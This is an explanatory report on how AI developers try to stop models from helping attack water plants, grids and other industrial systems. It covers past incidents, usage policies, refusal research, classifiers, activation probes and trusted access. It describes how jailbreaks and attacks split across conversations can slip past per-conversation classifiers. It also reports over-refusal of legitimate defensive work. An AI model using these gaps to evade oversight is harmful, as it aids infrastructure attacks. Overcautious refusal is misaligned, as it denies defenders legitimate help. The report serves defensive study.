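# AI safeguards against help with cyber-physical attacks, and how far they hold

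## What is a cyber-physical attack, and what help could an AI model give?

A cyber-physical attack uses computers to disrupt a physical process, such as treating drinking water, supplying electricity or running a factory. An attacker needs access to the computers that run the process and enough understanding of the process to make it go wrong in the intended way. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can explain technical documents, write software and, with the right tools, operate a computer themselves. Their developers therefore try to stop them from helping with attacks on machinery and infrastructure. It is hard to judge how much those safeguards matter without knowing how a plant works and what past attackers found difficult.

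### How computers run a water plant

A town's water plant has to keep the chlorine in drinking water near a chosen level, called the set point, which is high enough to kill germs and low enough for the water to be safe to drink. A sensor in the pipe measures the chlorine and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the set point, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, in this case a dosing pump, to speed up or slow down. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this kind of control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A typical system contains many such loops, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

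The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or motors. A town may have dozens of them, some in pumping stations miles from the treatment works. Operators monitor and control them all from one place using supervisory software called SCADA, which collects readings from the field every few seconds or every minute, raises alarms and sends new set points to the PLCs. The operator uses a display to see levels and flows and to change them. Much of what the operator knows about the plant comes through that display, so an intruder who can falsify it can keep the staff from noticing that something is going wrong.

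A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites typically have such systems. A waterworks is more likely to rely on something simpler, such as a switch that cuts off a dosing pump when the water stops flowing. Engineers used to keep safety systems physically separate from the control network, but some newer designs connect the two.

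An industrial control system (ICS) consists of controllers, SCADA software and displays. Together with the machinery it controls, it forms a cyber-physical system. Operational technology (OT) is the broader term for computers and networks that run physical processes, as distinct from the office IT that handles email, accounts and documents. OT and IT hardware is increasingly similar, but the priorities differ. A plant that runs day and night may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead, while an office can restart a server at short notice. NIST puts the lifetime of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT at ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. A weakness that an IT department would fix within days can remain in a pumping station for years. Many older controllers have no encryption or password protection and too little memory to add it, and software fixes arrive late because the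 owner and the vendor have to test each one first.

An attack on a company's office network can also stop its machinery without touching any controllers. The newsletter writer Hammer recounts, from US government records, how ransomware spread in February 2020 from a gas company's office network into its control network and locked the operators' screens. The controllers kept working. The attackers stopped the gas without needing to know anything about pipelines, because the company itself shut the pipeline for about two days when its staff could no longer see what the line was doing.

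### Getting in, and producing an effect

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on a control system into two stages that require quite different skills.

The intrusion resembles one at any other company. The attackers research the target, send a malicious email or log in with stolen passwords, set up a lasting connection, and move from machine to machine until they reach the control system. Many attackers go no further. The Havex malware gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, but when Assante and Lee wrote, nobody had found evidence that its operators went on to disrupt an industrial process.

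Producing a chosen physical effect is closer to engineering. The attackers have to learn the process, the decisions behind its design and the safety arrangements, then build something tailored to that one installation and test it on similar equipment, which they may need to buy. Most of this happens out of the victim's sight, and the attack may come long after the break-in. The difficulty depends on the effect they want. Assante and Lee put plain disruption at the easy end of their scale and manipulating the process in a designed, repeatable way at the hard end.

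Attackers need to understand the process they are targeting, because controlling the equipment may not be enough to cause harm. Hammer critiques a scenario in which someone breaks into a sewage works and raises the disinfectant dose to poison the town. Even with complete control of the dosing, the intruder would not poison anyone, because treated sewage normally flows into a river. Where a town does reuse it, as in Big Spring, Texas, the water goes through further purification and then through ordinary drinking-water plants before it reaches a tap.

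Attackers may not need to break into a network first if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet. Assante and Lee thought that well-built control networks were easier to defend than office networks, but that these direct connections removed the advantage.

### From Natanz to Aliquippa

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a difficult cyber-physical attack. It got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose network reportedly had no internet connection, and destroyed centrifuges, reportedly about 1,000 of them, while supplying false sensor readings so that nothing looked wrong. Assante and Lee cite estimates that the campaign began around 2006 or 2007, and report that investigators believed the attackers came to know the system at least as well as its operators. *To kill a centrifuge*, by the control-system specialist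 Ralph Langner, draws on the code and on intelligence about the plant's design. It describes an elaborate early payload that worked by overpressure and a simpler later one that changed the rotors' speed. News organisations have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has openly admitted responsibility.

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 needed much less custom engineering. Several people, working remotely, took over the control software of three electricity distributors and used it much as an operator would, opening breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers (230,000 by some counts) lost power for one to six hours. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), none of the malware on the companies' machines could have caused the outage. The attackers may have studied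 the networks for six months or more beforehand. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) traces the groundwork to phishing emails in May 2014.

*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, blames Russian state actors. It relies mainly on interviews with Ukrainian staff because the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. Despite the attackers' preparation, the lost electricity was roughly 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption. The distributors switched to manual operation and restored power the same day.

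A year later, attackers used malware to do the switching. The program, known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, hit a substation outside Kyiv shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. The attack was more sophisticated than the previous year's, but the blackout was shorter. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper, describes the program as the first malware to target an electric grid and its direct effects as unimpressive compared with what it made possible. The industrial security company Dragos found that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Dragos thinks they hoped to cause physical destruction, but the attempt failed, apparently because the attackers made a mistake.

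In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could have disabled the equipment meant to shut the plant down before a fault hurt someone. Instead, the plant went into emergency shutdown "on at least two occasions", according to a US Treasury statement quoted by CyberScoop. Staff blamed the first shutdown, in June, on a mechanical problem. The second, in August, led investigators to the malware, and nobody was hurt. The attackers probably didn't want the shutdowns, which gave them away, so it seems they broke in successfully but made mistakes in the engineering.

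The intrusion at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 was at the other end of the scale. The controller of a booster station that pumps water to two townships was exposed to the open internet and still had its factory password. A group called CyberAv3ngers got in and put an anti-Israel message on the screen (the controller's manufacturer is Israeli). Business Insurance's *CISA warns water authorities about hacking attempts* (2023) reported that the group took partial control of the station without affecting the water authority's operations. Staff took the unit offline and ran the station by hand.

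Aliquippa was one of many targets of the group, which CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The advisory reports at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. The seven agencies from four countries that later updated it warned that this sort of access could lead to deeper physical effects, but the harm they recorded was the simple kind, in which controllers stopped working.

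Even simple attacks can have physical effects. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and Hammer cites a finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic security requirements. Yet Hammer finds no case of a cyberattack that blacked out the US grid or sent contaminated water to an American tap. Attackers have often got in easily but have rarely caused large, deliberate physical harm. This may be partly because few people have wanted to cause it, but we can't tell from the incidents alone.

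### What a model could add

At a minimum, a model can explain basic concepts to a student, a plant technician or an attacker, such as what a set point is, how a PLC differs from an office computer, or why operators keep safety systems separate. NIST's free guide covers the same material in detail, so an attacker mostly gains convenience. Unlike with a manual, a newcomer can ask a model follow-up questions.

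Guidance for a specific target is more useful, because it helps with the part of the work that delayed past attackers. Assante and Lee point out that a lot of information about a plant is in engineering files on the company's office network, where intruders can steal them without reaching a controller. The attackers then have to read and understand those files. A model might shorten weeks of that reading to hours, and might supply some of the process knowledge that a team of ordinary hackers lacks. Its guidance could not account for what the files leave out, such as a valve that sticks or a night operator who always checks the tank by eye.

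Models can also write tools, from convincing phishing emails to malware for a particular kind of controller. Finding flaws in software is part of the same work, and AI systems were already good at it in August 2025. According to Hammer, seven of them searched 54 million lines of real code in the final of a US government competition that month and found 54 planted flaws and 18 unplanted ones, at about $152 a task. That was general software, though. Code for a physical process has to work on the actual equipment, and the failures of 2016 and 2017 suggest how easily it can fail to.

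In a 2013 analysis of Stuxnet, well before language models could program, Langner warned that experts could package their methods into point-and-click software for others to reuse. The skill needed to deploy an attack would then "drop dramatically", as Dark Reading reported in *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*. A capable model might also adapt such software to each new plant, which would further reduce the need for experts.

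Finally, a model can act as an agent. A person gives it a goal and access to tools, and it works through the steps itself, reading each result before choosing the next action. In Ukraine in 2015, several people had to operate the breakers at three companies within half an hour of one another, and agents could do that sort of work. Anthropic reported that attackers had already used its model as an agent to do most of the hands-on work in at least one espionage campaign. Control networks are easier to disrupt than the office systems such campaigns usually target. Assante and Lee warned that merely scanning for devices on a control network can interrupt communications or make equipment fail, so an agent's mistakes might expose the intruders early or cause unplanned damage.

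Developers' most familiar defence is refusal, which means training a model to decline certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can also watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download, run and alter on their own machine.

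A safeguard's value also depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than with the best alternative, such as a search engine, a manual or a hired engineer. Researchers try to measure uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. At Aliquippa, the uplift in getting in would have been close to zero, because trying a factory password takes no expertise. If the attackers had wanted to affect the water supply of those two townships in a specific way, a model that could explain the station's pumps and rewrite its control program might have helped them substantially.

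## Which requests do developers try to block, and why is the line hard to draw?

A developer that wants to withhold help with attacks will find it hard to decide which requests to block, because people who protect a plant need much of the same help as people who attack it. A consultant testing a utility's controllers looks for the same weaknesses as an intruder, often with the same tools. Security specialists call such work dual use.

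### Anthropic's four classes

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests it does and does not want its model Claude Fable 5 to fulfil. The list has four classes, and Anthropic may revise it. It describes how the model's safety classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests and answers and can block them, should behave.

The classifiers should block all requests in the prohibited class, which includes writing malware, deploying ransomware and moving stolen data out of a victim's network. The class also includes cyber-physical sabotage, which Anthropic describes as manipulating physical processes by digital means. Anthropic gives power, water, oil and gas, transport and medical devices as examples.

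High-risk dual use is work that security professionals do every day but that imitates an attack, such as breaking into a client's network, with the client's agreement, to find its weak points. It includes security assessments of industrial control systems, and Anthropic names PLCs, SCADA, operator displays and safety instrumented systems among the targets. Anthropic accepts that legitimate work differs from harmful work only in context, such as who is doing it and who authorised it. It blocks these requests anyway, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

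Low-risk dual-use requests tend to be defensive, such as scanning systems that anyone can already reach from the internet or finding software flaws that other tools can also find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The benign class covers general knowledge already in textbooks and ordinary protective work, such as configuring firewalls, installing software fixes, reading logs and responding to a break-in. Anthropic counts it as a false positive when the classifiers block one of these benign requests.

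Anthropic prohibits tasks mainly because they help attackers far more than defenders. Sabotaging a water supply is a clear example. Some other prohibited tasks are less clear, and Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use a few of them, including techniques for evading detection. It prohibits those because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. So the severity of the harm matters too, and for infrastructure it may matter more than which side benefits most.

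### Four requests about a water plant

Here is how four kinds of request about a town's waterworks would probably fall under Anthropic's classes.

| Request | Class | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a controller adjusts a dosing pump | Benign | Answer |
| Set up a firewall between the office and the control network | Benign | Answer |
| Assess the security of the plant's controllers | High-risk dual use | Block |
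| Alter the chemical dosing to cause harm | Prohibited | Block |

An explanation of how a controller works is easy to allow because it adds little to what is already in NIST's free guide. Firewall advice is even easier to allow, because it helps the owner keep intruders out and gives them almost nothing they can use.

The security assessment is harder because it produces a list of weaknesses, which helps both an owner who wants to fix them and an intruder who wants to exploit them. The list may help the intruder more when the equipment is old, because owners are slow to fix or replace it.

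Operators routinely change doses through computers, so even a request to alter the dosing, which looks like the clearest case, can be legitimate. An engineer who asks for help rewriting a control program to raise the chlorine level after a pipe repair is also manipulating a physical process by digital means. Only the word "sabotage" separates that job from the one Anthropic prohibits. A classifier would have to infer the difference from details such as whether the new dose stays within safe limits and whether the operators would still see it on their displays.

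None of the four requests is low-risk dual use, but a similar one might be. For example, a utility might ask for help finding which of its devices strangers can reach from the internet, a check that could have revealed the problem at Aliquippa. Anthropic puts scanning publicly accessible systems in the low-risk class and assessing control systems in the high-risk one, so this request arguably fits both.

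### The written rules at OpenAI and Google

Usage policies are rules for customers and are much less specific than Anthropic's list, but they still affect what a model does. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers look for violations of its policy, so when a rule is vague, whoever trains the classifier has to decide much of what counts as a violation.

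OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious cyber activity. An attack on a waterworks breaks that rule. A utility testing its own controllers probably doesn't, because the system doesn't belong to someone else. The policies mention critical infrastructure by name only in a rule against automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. That rule addresses a different problem, such as a legitimate operator letting a model run the pumps unsupervised.

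OpenAI's safety reports deal with industrial systems more directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists three catastrophic misuse scenarios: disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology or other critical infrastructure; a self-spreading attack on widely deployed software; and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, OpenAI assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs.

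OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives malware deployment, credential theft and the removal of stolen data as examples of what the model should refuse. OpenAI also reserves some advanced work for vetted users, including large-scale automated searches for software flaws and attacks that chain several flaws. Its published boundary therefore depends mostly on how advanced the work is, whereas Anthropic singles out control systems as a target. OpenAI's boundary also varies by customer. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra has a stricter setting in which it refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do.

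Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates malware, or harm or disruption to Google's or others' "infrastructure or services". It does not mention power, water or industrial systems. The quoted words would cover an attack on a plant, though they come under a heading about the security of services. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A security researcher might qualify, but the policy does not explain how to find out. Google may restrict more in practice than the policy states. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum Group, Google keeps its most cyber-capable configuration behind a separate access tier, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

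### Intent, topic or content

Suppose two people ask a model for help testing the same set of controllers, and one adds that the plant's owner hired them to do it. That claim seems relevant, because intent and authorisation separate a consultant from a criminal. But the model can't check whether it is true, and an attacker can write the same sentence.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that refusals should not depend on stated purpose. Most of them work at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. They gave three leading models two versions of a request to gather stored credentials and erase the activity logs, which differed only in their introductory text. All three models refused the version with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other. Three leading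 models also refused a request to copy content in bulk from a website that tries to prevent it, which seems less harmful than stealing credentials. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that a model's response can depend on a request's wording rather than on what the requested actions would do.

Because users can lie about their reasons, a developer could refuse everything on a topic, such as testing control systems, regardless of the stated reason. Anthropic's rule on industrial assessments comes close to this. But refusing by topic blocks honest users too. Linder and colleagues also find the standard catalogues of attack techniques too coarse for deciding what to refuse. They compare two requests for software that starts automatically, one for a Windows computer and one for a specialised network device. Three established frameworks classify both the same way, but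 security experts rated the network-device version as riskier, more technically demanding and less common in legitimate work.

Their alternative is to judge what the answer would contribute, ignoring any reason the user gives. Experts rate each request on five scales:

- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out, from almost none to nearly all of it.
- Offensive risk: how likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker, from negligible to catastrophic.
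- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply, from a non-expert's to that of someone with ten or more years in the field.
- Defensive benefit: how far the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often defenders make such requests.

The researchers developed these scales by rating sample requests and looking for pairs with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might still treat differently. They used each pair to work out what the ratings were missing, and continued until they found no other obvious pairs. A developer can write a rule in terms of the ratings. The strictest of the paper's three sample rules allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues say this rule would block a lot of legitimate work, and they don't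 recommend any particular rule.

In one of their examples, a user asks for three changes to a hospital's backup power system. Two are routine, but the third would delay emergency power under a certain condition. The stated purpose doesn't reveal the danger, and a rule based on topic would have to allow or block all work on backup power. The experts put the request in their highest risk category because it could lead to deaths.

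An assessment of a water plant's controllers would probably rate high on both the offensive-risk and defensive-benefit scales, so the developer would still have to choose which matters more. The frequency scale might even count against OT defenders. They are far fewer than the people looking after office computers, so even their legitimate requests are rare. Linder and colleagues treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, though not enough to establish intent.

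Experts did the rating by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance over how much experience a task requires. A working safeguard would need software to do the rating. An attacker could also split a job into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 as an example, and conclude that developers have to look across requests as well. They did not measure whether their approach would stop more attackers or refuse fewer defenders than current methods.

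### When the conversation changes the answer

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers to a request depend on the conversation before it. Three experts unanimously chose 150 real questions from a security forum, of which 50 were benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. The researchers put them to eight models, including two from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and recorded whether the model refused, gave limited help or complied fully, or whether the provider blocked the exchange.

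The models complied fully 75.3% of the time when researchers asked the ambiguous questions directly. The researchers then asked the same questions after an invented history in which the assistant had already refused or accepted the request twice. Compliance was 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. In a smaller repeat, refusals still lowered compliance, but acceptances no longer raised it.

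The models may have been right to become more cautious. Someone who repeats a request after two refusals may deserve more suspicion, although a frustrated engineer would do the same. The models still fully answered clearly harmless questions in 397 of 400 cases after an invented refusal.

In another test, the prompts moved in stages from explanation to feasibility to a limited demonstration, and then to a request for another version. Across 75 questions and eight models, full compliance fell from 74.2% when the models were asked directly to 57.2% in the staged conversations. For the high-risk questions, it fell from 102 of 200 responses, about half, to 64. Two of the OpenAI models complied more often in the staged conversations.

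The longer conversation may have helped some models detect what the steps would achieve together, information that is missing when a developer rates each request separately. But the number of full answers to benign questions also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so detecting danger can't be the whole explanation.

Yang and colleagues used scripted conversations, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models tested, also did the main classification of the responses, including its own. That could have biased the results, though three experts checked 200 responses from the direct and invented-history tests and confirmed every label. The questions were about security in general, so the percentages may differ for industrial systems.

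### What refusals cost the people who defend plants

Much of the help a small utility needs is in Anthropic's benign class. For example, a model should help with the basic precautions that were missing at Aliquippa. The inspection results that Hammer cites suggest that many other utilities lack them too. Safeguards mainly hinder owners who have taken these precautions and want to know what a determined intruder could still do.

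The standard models are very restrictive about that kind of work. In OpenAI's tests of defensive tasks, Astra with the usual safeguards completed 2.4% of those that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker can use a flaw. It completed 7.4% of red-teaming tasks, in which a security team simulates an attack. The figures are for cybersecurity in general, but proof-of-concept exploits are especially useful in OT, because when installing a fix means shutting down part of a plant, the owner needs to know which flaws justify a shutdown.

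Defenders may also lose access by mistake. OpenAI accepts in *Cybersecurity checks*, its guidance for businesses that build on its models, that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, though it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. A customer whose activity crosses certain thresholds can lose access to a model for seven days, unless an appeal succeeds sooner. The suspension can cover a whole organisation if it has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. A consultancy that tests the security of industrial plants seems particularly exposed to this.

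If Yang and colleagues' findings carry over to genuine refusals, a defender whom a model wrongly refuses may also do worse by asking again in the same conversation.

Developers respond that vetted defenders should get a less restricted model, which is known as trusted access. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's version of trusted access, Astra completed 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks, 76.9% of the red-teaming tasks, and all of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Outside advisers had already recommended something similar for GPT-5.5. They thought many kinds of authorised research should stay open to everyone if users worked on their own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up and produced only defensive results. They wanted to limit some more sensitive work to verified defenders, including the owners of the systems at risk.

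Checking who someone is gives much stronger evidence of intent than anything a model could infer from a single message, but few people can get access this way. OpenAI is starting with a limited set of organisations and plans to widen access over time, while Anthropic blocked control-system assessments on Fable 5 because it did not yet have good enough access controls. A large utility with its own security department can apply and wait, but many small American water systems probably have no one on staff to handle an application.

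## How do the safeguards work once a request is sent?

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic offers to the general public, to assess the security of a water plant's controllers. Anthropic classes this as high-risk dual use and intends to block it. The model's training may lead it to decline. While the model processes the request, a small detector checks its internal calculations for signs of cybersecurity work and can trigger a separate classifier. If the system blocks the exchange, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic can later search stored conversations for patterns of misuse and close the account.

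Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this arrangement as defence in depth. Each layer is imperfect, so the developer relies on an attacker having to get past several. This works best when the layers fail in different situations, and whether they do depends on the information available to each one.

### Refusal inside the model

Developers train a model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and helping with the rest. The model then bases its response on everything in the current conversation, including earlier messages, attached files and tool output. For example, it may detect that an attached control program would push a chemical dose past its safe limit. It normally has no record of what the same user asked in other conversations.

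Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous version, reports a test of this layer alone, with the outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, failing on about one request in 19. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat app, the figure rose to 99.53%, or about one failure in 213. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged the harm but included practical details. The test covered subjects such as illegal drugs and violence, so the rates for attacks on infrastructure may differ.

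The model rarely refused harmless requests in these tests, declining none without the instructions and 0.34% with them. It was less dependable in long conversations, where reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model.

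A model that can only comply or refuse handles dual-use requests badly. OpenAI introduced an alternative, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It trains the model on the content of its answers. A grader lowers the reward for unsafe content, more so for serious violations, and gives safe answers a higher reward the more helpful they are. A model trained this way might explain in general terms how utilities test their controllers but leave out the working steps. This method resembles the content-based approach of Linder and colleagues and shares its weakness, which is that a patient user might collect several safe answers and combine them.

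### The probe and the second classifier

To produce each new word, a language model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that go with a particular subject. Because the model calculates the activations anyway, a probe needs little extra computation, and Anthropic can use one to screen all of Fable's traffic. The probe sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, which is a language model. The results from the probe and the second classifier together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

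Running a language model over every conversation would take a lot of computing power, while a probe alone would probably be too crude to tell a question about firewalls from a request for help breaking in. Because a probe reads the model's activations, it may also catch disguised requests that a filter for suspicious words would miss. The model still has to work out what an oddly worded request means, and this may leave a trace in the activations. The probe may have nothing to detect if the user never reveals the purpose of the request.

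Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, altering some to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

That emphasis should help when an attack unfolds over many steps in one conversation, because a step that looks routine by itself may clearly belong to an intrusion when the classifier also has the other steps. But the system assesses each conversation separately, so an attack split across several conversations, or several companies' models, can look harmless in each. Outside testers of Fable 5.1 ran into this limit with tasks that Anthropic's policy allows on their own.

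### The weaker model that answers instead

When a request is blocked, the user usually still gets an answer. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, but to Opus 5 for biology.

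The fallback makes mistakes less harmful, since a technician whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets help. It also means that a block mainly limits how capable that help is. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired so consistently that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no uplift on these tasks beyond what the older model gives.

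Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so a request to sabotage a water supply should fail there as well. If Opus 4.8 would answer a request, switching to this older model protects a plant only when the attacker needed something it can't do. The switch may barely hinder someone who mainly wants help understanding a stolen engineering manual.

### Review and account bans

Reviewing stored conversations gives the company its broadest view, because a human or automated reviewer can compare many conversations from one account. A reviewer might worry about a user who asks about a brand of controller on Monday and a town's pumping stations on Thursday, even if neither question would stand out on its own.

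Review depends on keeping the data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic retains it for 30 days to manage malicious activity. The attackers in Ukraine may have spent six months or more studying the electricity distributors, so records of the early steps in a similar campaign could be deleted before it ends. Long preparation also gives reviewers a chance to act before anything physical happens. They would have much less chance against an intrusion like the one at Aliquippa, and they can't take back an answer that the user already has.

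A company that finds misuse can close the account, or suspend it temporarily, as OpenAI does. This stops later requests from the same account, including harmless-looking ones that a classifier would pass. But the user may open a new account, go to another provider or download an open-weight model.

### The safety margin and what it costs

A classifier typically produces a score for how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the cut-off score at which blocking begins. A lower cut-off misses fewer attacks but also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off low to create a safety margin. For Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any previous model.

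The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks only get answers to requests slightly past the classifier's boundary. If a wide band of mostly harmless requests lies there, those answers help an attacker little.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average hides large differences between users, since a security engineer may trigger the safeguards all day while someone drafting letters may never do so. Two days after the release, Bai (2026) collected complaints from security researchers in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force wrote that the model refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche thought it was reacting to keywords. The safeguards are more elaborate than a keyword list, but a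 cautious classifier can look like one to users. Anthropic conceded that the filters were stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them.

After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Independent benchmarks show that the safeguards can reduce performance much more on some tests than on others. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.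 Long tasks may be especially prone to false alarms, since each step could trigger one.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology and cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. If the classifiers still caught the dangerous requests after the change, most of the requests they had been blocking were in the margin.

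### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Since Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic has let any user search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers use that search more often than defenders do. The change probably helps software companies more than water plants, because a utility rarely has the source code of the controllers it buys and is likely to need the search that is still blocked.

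Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, yet it expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In a sample of purely defensive work, such as patching known flaws and responding to break-ins, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. It also got the top score on Anthropic's own test of harmful examples, which is reassuring, but means the test can't show whether its successor is any better.

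Fable 5.2, which followed in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing. Pogorelec reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Penetration testing and exploit writing remain off limits. The figures count both correct and mistaken blocks, so they don't directly measure the false-positive rate. But if real attacks are rare, nearly all the blocks that disappeared must have been mistakes or part of the margin.

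### Why most blocked requests are harmless

For example, suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier detects 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- It catches 99 of the 100 malicious requests and misses one.
- It blocks 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about 100,000.

Only about one blocked request in a thousand is malicious, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. Better detection would hardly change this, because the classifier misses only one attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would prevent about 90,000 wrong blocks, but the classifier would still block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it caught.

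A second stage can reduce false alarms further. If another classifier with the same error rates checked everything the first one flagged, and their mistakes were independent, the 100,000 wrong blocks would fall to about 1,000. Roughly one more attack would be missed, because two classifiers that each catch 99% of attacks would both flag only about 98%. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because a harmless question about exploits is likely to mislead both classifiers. Both of Anthropic's stages also contribute to the final decision, so this calculation only illustrates the principle.

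Counting flags per account can help even more. Say the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and five accounts send all the malicious ones. Each of those five would almost certainly collect more than 15 flags. A harmless account would have about one chance in 730,000 of collecting five or more. A reviewer who checked only accounts with at least five flags would find all the attackers and, on average, fewer than one innocent user.

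This assumes that false alarms occur at random. Someone who tests industrial controllers for a living might send 20 suspicious requests out of 20, and so might an attacker. Their requests could be identical, in which case no cut-off would separate them and the developer would need to know who was asking.

### Trusted access

Developers address that problem through trusted access. Anthropic launched its first such programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 to let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest cybersecurity model. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the programme began with about 50 members and grew to roughly 200, all of which had to meet security criteria. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough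 for a general release of such a model.

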